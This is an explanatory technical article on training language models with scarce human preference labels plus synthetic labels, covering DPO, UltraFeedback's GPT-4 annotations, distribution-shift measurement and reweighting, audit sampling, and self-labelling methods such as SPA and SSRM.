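# Supplementing scarce human preference labels with synthetic ones, and training robustly when the two sets differ

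## Preference labels, and the two sets a developer starts with

A large language model learns first to predict text and then, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to imitate good answers to instructions. Developers usually add a further stage, preference training, in which they collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. They still take time and money, so a developer rarely has as many as training could use. The developer therefore starts with a small set of trusted labels, called the seed, and a much larger unlabelled pool. A common remedy is to have a model supply the missing judgements, which are called synthetic labels.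 Whether the pool helps depends on how good the synthetic labels are and how well the training method handles wrong ones.

### What one label records

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a response y_w that the annotator preferred, and a response y_l that they rejected (w and l stand for winner and loser). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such pairs at the AI company Anthropic by having crowdworkers chat with a language model. At each turn the worker saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences. They weighted the rest equally, so each remaining label records only which of the two replies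 the worker preferred.

To learn from such bits a developer needs an assumption about how choices come about. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden number, its reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

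where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 0.5 gives 62%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model therefore expects annotators to pick the lower-reward response now and then, mostly when the two are close. It has no separate place for a systematic bias. If an annotator always favours the longer answer, the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices perfectly well, with length built into the reward.

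A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden numbers. Developers often take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs. (All logarithms here are natural.) Bai and colleagues checked whether the resulting probabilities matched crowdworkers' choices. The match was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. This is decent evidence that Bradley–Terry describes crowd choices, at least on data resembling the training data.

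In the original recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains the policy, meaning the language model, to produce high-reward responses. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable.

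### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Most of the work on synthetic preference labels discussed here builds on DPO, and its derivation takes only a few lines.

The RLHF objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the policy π and the reference model π_ref. The policy that does this best has a known form:

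π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating it is expensive, which made this formula hard to use directly. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

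Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. What is left is the margin,

ξ = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(ξ). The quantity β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response: it is high when training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model. A policy trained this way doubles as a reward model, and this is what makes self-annotation possible, since a developer can compare the implicit rewards of two new responses and take the higher one as the winner.

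Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowered that of the other by 2. The margin is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss 0.97.

| Margin ξ | Loss −log σ(ξ) | Weight of the pair in the update, σ(−ξ) |
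|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column comes from the gradient of the loss. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l in proportion to σ(−ξ), so the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The weighting is sensible when labels are clean, but with synthetic labels, a pair that the policy ranks correctly but whose label is flipped is indistinguishable from a pair that the policy has yet to learn. If the margin under the flipped label is −3, that label carries about twenty times the weight that the correct one would.

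### The running case, and three kinds of unlabelled data

The running example from here on is an experiment by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Spread Preference Annotation*. They began with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They kept the prompt, responses and label for 2,000 pairs (3.3%) and only the prompts for the rest, which they split into batches of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for three rounds of synthetic labelling. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the same split in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*. The developer in this example therefore starts with 2,000 labelled pairs and 58,000 further prompts.

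The scarcity is artificial, because UltraFeedback also has labels for the other 58,000 prompts and the experimenters hide them. The hidden labels mostly can't be used to check the synthetic ones. They belong to responses that came with the dataset, whereas Kim and colleagues had the policy write two new responses to each prompt. Those new responses have no gold label (the label an experiment treats as correct).

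Bare prompts like these are the most demanding kind of unlabelled data, since the developer must produce both responses and the preference label. They also make the two sets differ from the start, because other models wrote the responses in the labelled pairs, while the policy writes the responses in the pool.

Sometimes a developer already has pairs of responses and lacks only the labels. In one experiment, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) kept UltraFeedback's response pairs but replaced their labels with judgments from PairRM, a model that ranks responses. Because these pairs also have original labels, a developer can count how often the synthetic labels disagree with them.

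The third possibility is a set of single responses, each with its prompt but no competing response. Such responses are plentiful because data collected for supervised fine-tuning has this form. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, combined 611 or 6,113 labelled UltraFeedback pairs with 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a dataset of instructions and answers. The Bradley–Terry model applies only to pairs, so they had to use a reward threshold in place of the missing response. Gains from single responses are also harder to interpret, because some of the benefit may come from training on more good text, whatever the quality of the labels. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model answered a question about sewing on a button with a list of materials and numbered steps much like those in a similar UltraChat answer.

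### Who labelled UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the *UltraFeedback* dataset as a substitute for human feedback, using GPT-4 to judge the responses, and their comparison of datasets lists its annotator as "AI". They gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to write responses. GPT-4 then received the instruction with all four responses and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for every score. The widely used "binarized" version turns these scores into preference pairs by taking the response with the highest overall score as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser.

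Several later papers treat UltraFeedback's labels as human preferences, although they come from GPT-4. Kim and colleagues correctly define their gold labels as the ones UltraFeedback provides, but describe their seed throughout as human-annotated. Chu and colleagues write of 2,000 "human-labeled preferences", and Lee and colleagues also call their labelled pairs human-annotated. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, use the winning responses in UltraFeedback as examples of what people prefer. On UltraFeedback, these experiments measure how well a method extends GPT-4's scoring from a few prompts to many. That is still useful to know, and comparisons between methods remain fair because every method gets the same labels. But showing that a method agrees with human preferences, rather than with GPT-4's, would take separate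 evidence.

Cui and colleagues took 400 pairs, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other test sets, and asked three students to judge each as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students agreed with one another about as often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a higher figure of over 80% for strong models, about the same as the agreement among human experts. Ties may explain part of the gap, since a third possible answer leaves more room to disagree. GPT-4 seems to be about as good a stand-in for one annotator as another annotator would be, but it may make different kinds of errors. On reasoning tasks its judgments diverged from the students', and when an expert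 worked out the correct answers, they were close to the students' judgments.

The usual source of human labels is HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworker comparisons from Bai and colleagues. It has roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming, where workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse of the two. These labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on comparisons without ties, where guessing gives 50%. Workers weren't expected to check facts and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A smaller, more carefully screened team can do better. The roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

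A developer who replaces UltraFeedback's 2,000 labels with 2,000 from people will probably start with noisier labels than the published experiments did. GPT-4 applied one written standard to every response, whereas people in a crowd apply different standards, and 2,000 pairs are too few to average out much of that variation.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the experiments report results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, which both use a model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Because model judges tend to favour long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression on the judge's verdicts to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally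 long. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-turn questions, in eight categories, on a 10-point scale.

In the running case, GPT-4 models labelled the seed, wrote the rival answers and judged which answers won. A higher win rate therefore shows that the policy's answers have moved towards what GPT-4 ranks highly. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives some reason to think that people would see an improvement too. It cites a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled win rates and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, up from 0.93 without the length correction. But that correlation covers a broad range of models, so it is weaker evidence about a model trained on GPT-4's own labels, which may have learned to give answers that GPT-4 ranks more highly than people do.

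Kim and colleagues' results with the labelled set alone provide a baseline for later results. Their starting model, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, had a length-controlled win rate of 7.58%. DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs raised it to 9.03%, and two other random draws of 2,000 pairs gave 8.74% and 9.54%. Training on roughly 500 or 1,000 pairs barely helped (7.85% and 7.68%), while 10% of the UltraFeedback dataset, about 6,000 pairs, gave 11.37%. Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained from the same base model with all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.75%.

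## Measuring how the labelled and unlabelled sets differ

A preference pair comes about in steps: someone writes a prompt, one or more models write two responses, and an annotator picks the better one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of the whole pair as a product that follows these steps. In the notation used here,

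p(x, y, y′, s) = p(x) · p(y, y′ | x) · p(s | x, y, y′),

where s records which response the annotator preferred. The labelled set and the pool can differ in any of these factors. A developer needs to know which, because reweighting the existing labels can often correct for different prompts or responses, whereas a different labelling rule calls for new labels.

### Prompts, responses and labelling rules

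Prompts differ when the two sets come from different users or products. A developer might have labels for general chat but an unlabelled pool of mostly programming questions. This problem doesn't arise in the running case, because Kim and colleagues drew their 2,000 labelled pairs at random from the same dataset as the other 58,000 prompts.

The responses in the running case differ because the policy wrote only those in the pool. The same happens whenever a developer reuses labels collected on an older model's output. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* measured the gap on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts by comparing the probability a policy gave its own responses with the probability it gave the dataset's. Depending on the model, the policy's own response was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons.

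The labelling rule can differ for two reasons. The pool's users may want something different from what the seed's annotators wanted, or the model that labels the pool may apply its own standard. Xu and colleagues illustrate the first with a user who is stressed at work and asks for advice. One response is sympathetic and the other lists practical steps, and a model trained on people who prefer sympathy will give the wrong kind of response to people who want the steps. Even a single annotator's scores can be turned into labels by two different rules. The binarized version of UltraFeedback picks winners by GPT-4's overall score, while *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the average of GPT-4's scores on four criteria, and the two methods can rank the same pair of responses differently.

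A developer can compare prompts and responses directly, because both sets contain the text (or will, once the policy has answered the pool's prompts). But no statistic computed from the text can show whether the pool's users would label pairs the way the seed's annotators do, because the prompts and responses would look the same even if the two groups disagreed about every pair.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

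The general way to compare the text is to train a classifier on a mix of items from both sets to estimate c(z), the probability that item z came from the pool. If it does no better than chance on items it hasn't seen, it has detected no difference between the sets. Training one classifier on prompts alone and another on prompts with their responses shows whether a difference lies in the prompts or the responses. In the running case, the first should do no better than chance and the second should easily distinguish the sets.

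The developer should test the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each set, because the pool is 29 times larger than the seed and a classifier that always predicts "pool" would be right 96.7% of the time. The developer should also shuffle the order of the responses in each pair. Preference datasets tend to list the winning response first, and the classifier may otherwise use that order, rather than the text, to tell the sets apart.

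The classifier's output also gives a weight for each labelled pair. Write n_L and n_U for the sizes of the labelled set and the pool, and p_L and p_U for their distributions. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly calibrated classifier outputs

c(z) = n_U p_U(z) / [n_U p_U(z) + n_L p_L(z)].

Dividing c by 1 − c cancels the denominator and leaves n_U p_U(z) / [n_L p_L(z)]. Multiplying by n_L/n_U then gives the density ratio,

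w(z) = p_U(z) / p_L(z) = (n_L / n_U) · c(z) / (1 − c(z)).

A weight of 3 means that items like z are three times as common in the pool as in the seed. In the running case, n_L/n_U is 1/29, so a pair with c = 0.967 has a weight of about 1. The weight rises to 3.4 at c = 0.99 and 34 at c = 0.999, so a small error in c near 1 can change it tenfold. Zhu and colleagues use such classifier weights in their robust objective, DoRA, and cap them for this reason.

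With these weights, a developer can estimate averages over the pool from the seed's labels. The average loss on the pool equals the average over the seed of w times the loss, provided the labelling rule is the same in both. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't need a classifier, because they know which policy wrote the labelled responses and which is writing the new ones. The prompts and the labelling rule are the same in both cases, so those factors cancel and the weight is the new policy's probability for the two responses divided by the old policy's. This doesn't work in the running case, because nobody can compute the probability that UltraFeedback's mixture of 17 models assigned to a response.

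### What reweighting costs

Weighted averages are noisier than plain ones, because a few heavily weighted pairs dominate them. If every pair's loss has variance v, a weighted average has variance v · Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n pairs has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose programming questions make up 10% of the 2,000 labelled pairs and 55% of the pool. The 200 programming pairs get a weight of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5, and the other 1,800 get 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The weights add up to 1,100 + 900 = 2,000, and their squares to 6,050 + 450 = 6,500. The effective sample size is 2,000²/6,500, or about 615. That could be a serious loss, given that Kim and colleagues saw almost no gain from training on 500 or 1,000 pairs. (The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how useful the pairs are for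 training.)

A developer can recover some precision by flattening the weights, which means raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights in this example become 2.35 and 0.71, and the effective sample size rises to about 1,517. This introduces bias because programming questions now carry 27% of the total weight, although they make up 55% of the pool.

Ratios for whole responses need far more flattening than this, because each is a product over all the response's tokens and quickly becomes enormous. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They retrained a reward model with these weights as the policy moved away from the labelled responses. Another reward model took the place of people throughout. On a summarization task, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries. The win rate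 was 68.6% after one reweighted retraining and 71.7% after two. But their method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, and that change alone raised the win rate to 67.5% with the original reward model. Reweighting therefore seems to account for the smaller part of the gain, though each figure comes from a single training run.

### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting can only change how much existing pairs count. If 40% of the pool is in Spanish and the whole seed is in English, no labelled pair can represent the Spanish ones. The effective sample size does not reveal this gap, because every English pair has the same weight, 0.6, and the formula therefore returns the full 2,000. A better check is the average weight over the seed, which should be 1 when the seed covers everything in the pool. Here it is 0.6, and the shortfall of 0.4 is the share of the pool that the seed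 misses. Because a real classifier's weights are imperfect, reading some of the pool items with c closest to 1 is also useful.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response some probability, so in theory the ratio always exists. This helps little with 2,000 pairs, because a response that the older model would write once in a billion attempts won't be among them.

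Reweighting also doesn't correct for a change in the labelling rule. The label factor cancels out of Ackermann and colleagues' weight because they assume that this rule hasn't changed.

### Drawing an audit sample

Finding out whether the labelling rule differs takes new labels. The developer draws pairs at random from the pool, has people label them without seeing the synthetic labels, and counts how often the two agree. With n pairs and an agreement rate of a, the 95% margin of error is roughly

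1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n).

For 200 pairs and 75% agreement, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.031, or about 6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 69% and 81%. Halving the margin takes 800 pairs. Splitting the 200 pairs evenly across eight topics leaves 25 per topic and a margin of 17 points for each, which is too wide to be informative.

That is precise enough to tell good synthetic labels from poor ones, but much too imprecise to choose between two similar labelling methods. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) makes this point about validation sets in image classification. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that holds whatever the true error rate is, it estimates that measuring an error rate to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples. For 200 pairs, the same bound gives a margin of 9.6 points. Scoring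 both methods on the same examples removes some of the noise, but in that study's experiments, with realistically small validation sets, the remaining noise was still larger than the differences between methods.

Agreement with auditors can also misstate the accuracy of synthetic labels, because auditors make mistakes too. If auditors are right 85% of the time, synthetic labels are right a share b of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b). Agreement of 75% then implies that b is about 86%, so the flip rate is about 14%, well below the 25% disagreement rate. If the auditors and the model share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the synthetic labels instead look more accurate than they are.

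An audit can also help to locate the problem. Suppose a reward model trained on the seed agrees with 80% of 200 held-out seed labels, 77% after those labels are reweighted to resemble the pool, and 65% of 200 audit labels. Differences in the text would explain 3 points of the fall. The other 12 would come from a different labelling rule, parts of the pool that the seed doesn't cover, or bad weights. With weights like those in the programming example, though, the 200 held-out pairs give only as much information as about 62 unweighted pairs, so the margin of error on the 12-point gap is also about 12 points. The comparison also requires the same kind of annotator for the seed and the audit sample. If GPT-4 labelled the seed and people label the audit sample, the gap will include disagreements between GPT-4 and people.

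The audit pairs have to be a random sample. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces labelling by asking a trusted judge to label only the pairs from a large prompt pool on which two reward models disagree most. This ranks reward models efficiently, but it can't show how often either model is right across the pool, because the judge never sees the pairs that both models rank the same way.

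### How much mismatch matters

Researchers first met this problem in image classification. *Realistic Evaluation* describes an experiment with 400 labelled images for each of six kinds of animal, plus unlabelled images from four classes. As more of those four classes fell outside the original six, the unlabelled images helped less, and eventually they could make the classifier worse than one trained on the labelled images alone. The experimenters didn't re-tune their settings for each mixture, which might have narrowed the gap. *RealMix* (2019) later reported a method that beat the labelled-only baseline even when the unlabelled images differed significantly, and *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022) surveys methods built for the problem. The analogy with preferences is loose, because a picture of a truck has no correct label among six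 animals, while most preference pairs have a better response even when the prompt is unfamiliar.

For preference data, the most direct evidence comes from testing reward models on data unlike their training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same six language models to train explicit reward models, which have an added output layer, and implicit ones, which use DPO's implicit reward. For models trained on UltraFeedback, they changed the wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test responses, and changed the subject by testing on maths and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths problems, they changed the wording by testing on another maths benchmark, and the subject by testing on general chat and code.

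| Training data | Reward model | Similar test data | Different wording | Different subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 75.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 64.6% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Explicit | 97.1% | 98.8% | 50.5% |
| RewardMATH | Implicit | 97.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so both kinds of model learned almost nothing from maths that carried over to other subjects. But mismatch doesn't always lower accuracy. Implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback did better on maths and code than on UltraFeedback itself, perhaps because correct and wrong solutions are easier to tell apart than good and slightly worse chat answers.

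Implicit reward models are sensitive to wording, which matters a good deal for self-annotation. Razin and colleagues trace this sensitivity to how training on one response changes the rewards of others. When an explicit model learns that a response is good, the reward also rises for responses with similar internal representations, which largely capture meaning. In an implicit model the effect also depends on the exact tokens, and raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of a paraphrase. In a small experiment on agreeing or disagreeing with statements, implicit models ranked every original response correctly but got only about 2% right after paraphrasing, while explicit models stayed at 100%. A policy that labels its own responses after training on a seed written by other models faces a milder change in wording, so the 60.2% in the table is probably a better guide to its accuracy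 than the 64.6%.

How well a reward model separates correct from incorrect answers depends on which model wrote them, even when the prompts stay the same. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measures this on five benchmarks using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 0.658 on answers written by Llama-3-8B, 0.586 on GPT-4o-mini's and 0.561 on Claude 3 Haiku's. Three InternLM2 reward models also did best on answers from one of the two open models and worse on those from GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

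Evidence about new prompts is harder to interpret. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are unpublished questions from real users, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. However, the task also changed from picking the better of two responses to picking the best of four. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would pick the best of four only about 73% of the time (0.9³), if the comparisons were independent. The change of format could therefore explain most of the drop.

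*RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to testing a change in the labelling rule. Each test item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a separate prompt to suit each one, so the preferred response changes with the prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tops Malik and colleagues' ranking with 84.1%, where guessing gives 25%, but it ranks only 68.0% of *RMGAP*'s pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Cui and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. Their reward model trained on GPT-4's overall scores matched two other versions on three test sets but fell clearly behind both on WebGPT, which none of the versions had been trained on.

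The effect on the trained policy depends on the kind of mismatch. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B, either on its own responses or on responses from aya-3B. Training on its own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings, whereas training on aya-3B's gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. When all the responses come from other models, the choice of those models seems to matter much less. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs with responses from weak, middling or strong models gave average scores between 57.3 and 58.1. The choice of prompts had a larger effect on particular skills. About 20,000 pairs with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 43.9, while half as many with prompts from UltraChat raised it to 47.5.

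## Producing synthetic labels: self-ranking and pseudo-labelling

How a developer labels the pool depends on whether it holds prompts alone, pairs of responses or single responses.

### Asking the model to grade its own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write responses and to grade them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, and 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked several answers to each Open Assistant prompt but hadn't given scores or reasons, so Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write the evaluations and kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

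Each round of training then began with new prompts, which a separate, fixed model wrote in the style of the old ones. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt. It then graded each response out of 5, following instructions to award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because grades vary between runs, each response's final grade was the average of three runs. The highest- and lowest-graded responses to each prompt formed a preference pair, unless their grades were equal, and the model was trained on these pairs with DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

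The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round and 20.44% after the second. These figures are not length-controlled, so longer answers may account for part of the rise. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve. Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows. This is to be expected, since a model that can't solve a problem will struggle to grade its own attempts at it.

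The method also needs a model that can judge which response is better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) gave five smaller models a rubric and asked them to relabel pairs from three preference datasets. The table shows how often each model agreed with the original label. Guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
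|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 63.4% | 71.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% |

The two smallest models performed at about chance. Automatic prompt optimization barely helped. It changed Qwen 3 0.6B's score by at most 0.2 points on any dataset and raised Gemma 3 4B's by at most 2 points on UltraFeedback. No judge did better than chance on HH-RLHF. This is surprising for a 14-billion-parameter model, and the rubric may have been a poor fit for what the crowdworkers were asked to do. A developer should test a prompted judge on the seed before using it to label anything.

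Later methods mostly stopped prompting a model to grade responses. Some infer the preference from the policy's own probabilities, and others train a dedicated model to compare responses.

### SPA: ranking two new responses by implicit reward

Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), the method in the running case, takes the first of these routes. Kim and colleagues use the seed to teach the policy a preference, then spread that preference over new prompts:

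1. Train the starting model on the 2,000 labelled pairs with DPO.
2. Have the resulting policy write two responses, y₁ and y₂, to each of the first 8,000 prompts.
3. Compute both implicit rewards and mark the response with the higher one as the winner.
4. Train the policy on these new pairs, smoothing the labels that look doubtful, and return to step 2 with the next batch of prompts.

Step 3 puts the implicit reward from DPO into the Bradley–Terry model:

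P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]).

Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy's log-probability is higher than the reference model's by 4 for y₁ and by 1 for y₂. The reward difference is 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57, so SPA marks y₁ as the winner.

This is why SPA needs no separate judge. DPO has already turned the policy into a reward model, so the developer can score two finished responses from their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Neither model has to follow a rubric or write an evaluation. Yuan and colleagues lost some of their pairs to ties, but ties almost never occur here because the rewards are continuous. The standard for ranking responses also comes from the seed data, whereas a prompted judge's standard comes from its earlier training.

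Self-ranked labels are often wrong. Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models ranked only 60% to 65% of UltraFeedback-style pairs correctly, and there is little reason to expect a policy trained on 2,000 pairs to do better. The labels also contain no new information about what people prefer. A response wins because training on the seed raised its probability more than the other response's, so training on that label pushes the policy further in the same direction. The pool does let the policy train on new prompts, with responses it would actually write.

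A hard label throws away the model's uncertainty, since a 57% preference and a 99% preference both become "y₁ won". SPA therefore smooths the labels about which the model in training is least confident. A smoothed label gives the marked winner a probability of 1 − α instead of 1, and the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(ξ) − α log σ(−ξ).

The pair's weight in the update is then 1 − α − σ(ξ), which is the ordinary DPO weight minus α. With α = 0.1, the weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The weight reaches zero when the margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and is negative beyond that, so training no longer widens the margin without limit. Smoothing does not help with labels that are wrong but assigned with high confidence.

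Kim and colleagues report that SPA, using 3.3% of UltraFeedback's labels, raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points and gave better results than training on all the labels. Lee and colleagues later ran SPA as a baseline and found much smaller gains. With 1% of the labels, SPA had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% on Mistral-7B, against 17.0% for DPO on the labelled pairs alone, and 13.4% against 12.1% on Llama3-8B. With 10% of the labels, the gains were 1.1 and 1.5 points. Possible reasons for the difference are that Lee and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, ran two rounds instead of three, and had no particular incentive to get the most out of a rival method. Still, a developer with a modern instruction-tuned model is closer to their situation than to Kim and colleagues'.

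Chu and colleagues' SSAPO combines self-annotation of this kind with a worst-case training objective.

### SSRM: pseudo-labels with a confidence filter

When the pool already contains pairs of responses, the policy doesn't have to generate any. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SSRM, which trains a reward model by adapting self-training, an old technique in which a model learns from its own most confident predictions. The reward model can then label data for DPO or supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

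For Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, the reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses, marked A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. The probability p of that letter serves as its confidence. He and colleagues randomized the order of the responses, so that the model couldn't learn to favour a position. After training on the labelled pairs, SSRM repeats three steps:

- give every unlabelled pair the label that the model considers more likely;
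- keep the pairs for which p is at least 0.8;
- train the model again on the labelled pairs plus the ones it kept.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.4. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, no more than a fifth of the labels that pass the filter will be wrong. Each round relabels the whole pool, so later rounds can remove earlier mistakes.

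He et al. tested SSRM on a mixture of eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs, hiding most of the labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark where the reward model must pick the better of two responses.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Labelled pairs only | After one round | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
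| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

For Llama3-8B, the pseudo-labels recovered 15.4 of the 17.4 points that the hidden labels would have added. Gemma-2B's average is less reassuring than it looks, because after three rounds the model still scored only 53.8% on safety and 35.7% on the harder chat questions, where random guessing would score 50%. He and colleagues attribute the 35.7% to a conflict between the two chat categories, one of which rewards longer answers and the other shorter ones.

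They also applied SSRM to PairRM, an existing reward model, without using any labelled pairs from their own data. Its average score rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mainly because its safety score rose from 39.8% to 84.1% in a single round. Better labels can't easily explain this, since the model that produced them got most safety comparisons wrong. The extra training may have changed something more general, such as how the model handles refusals, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

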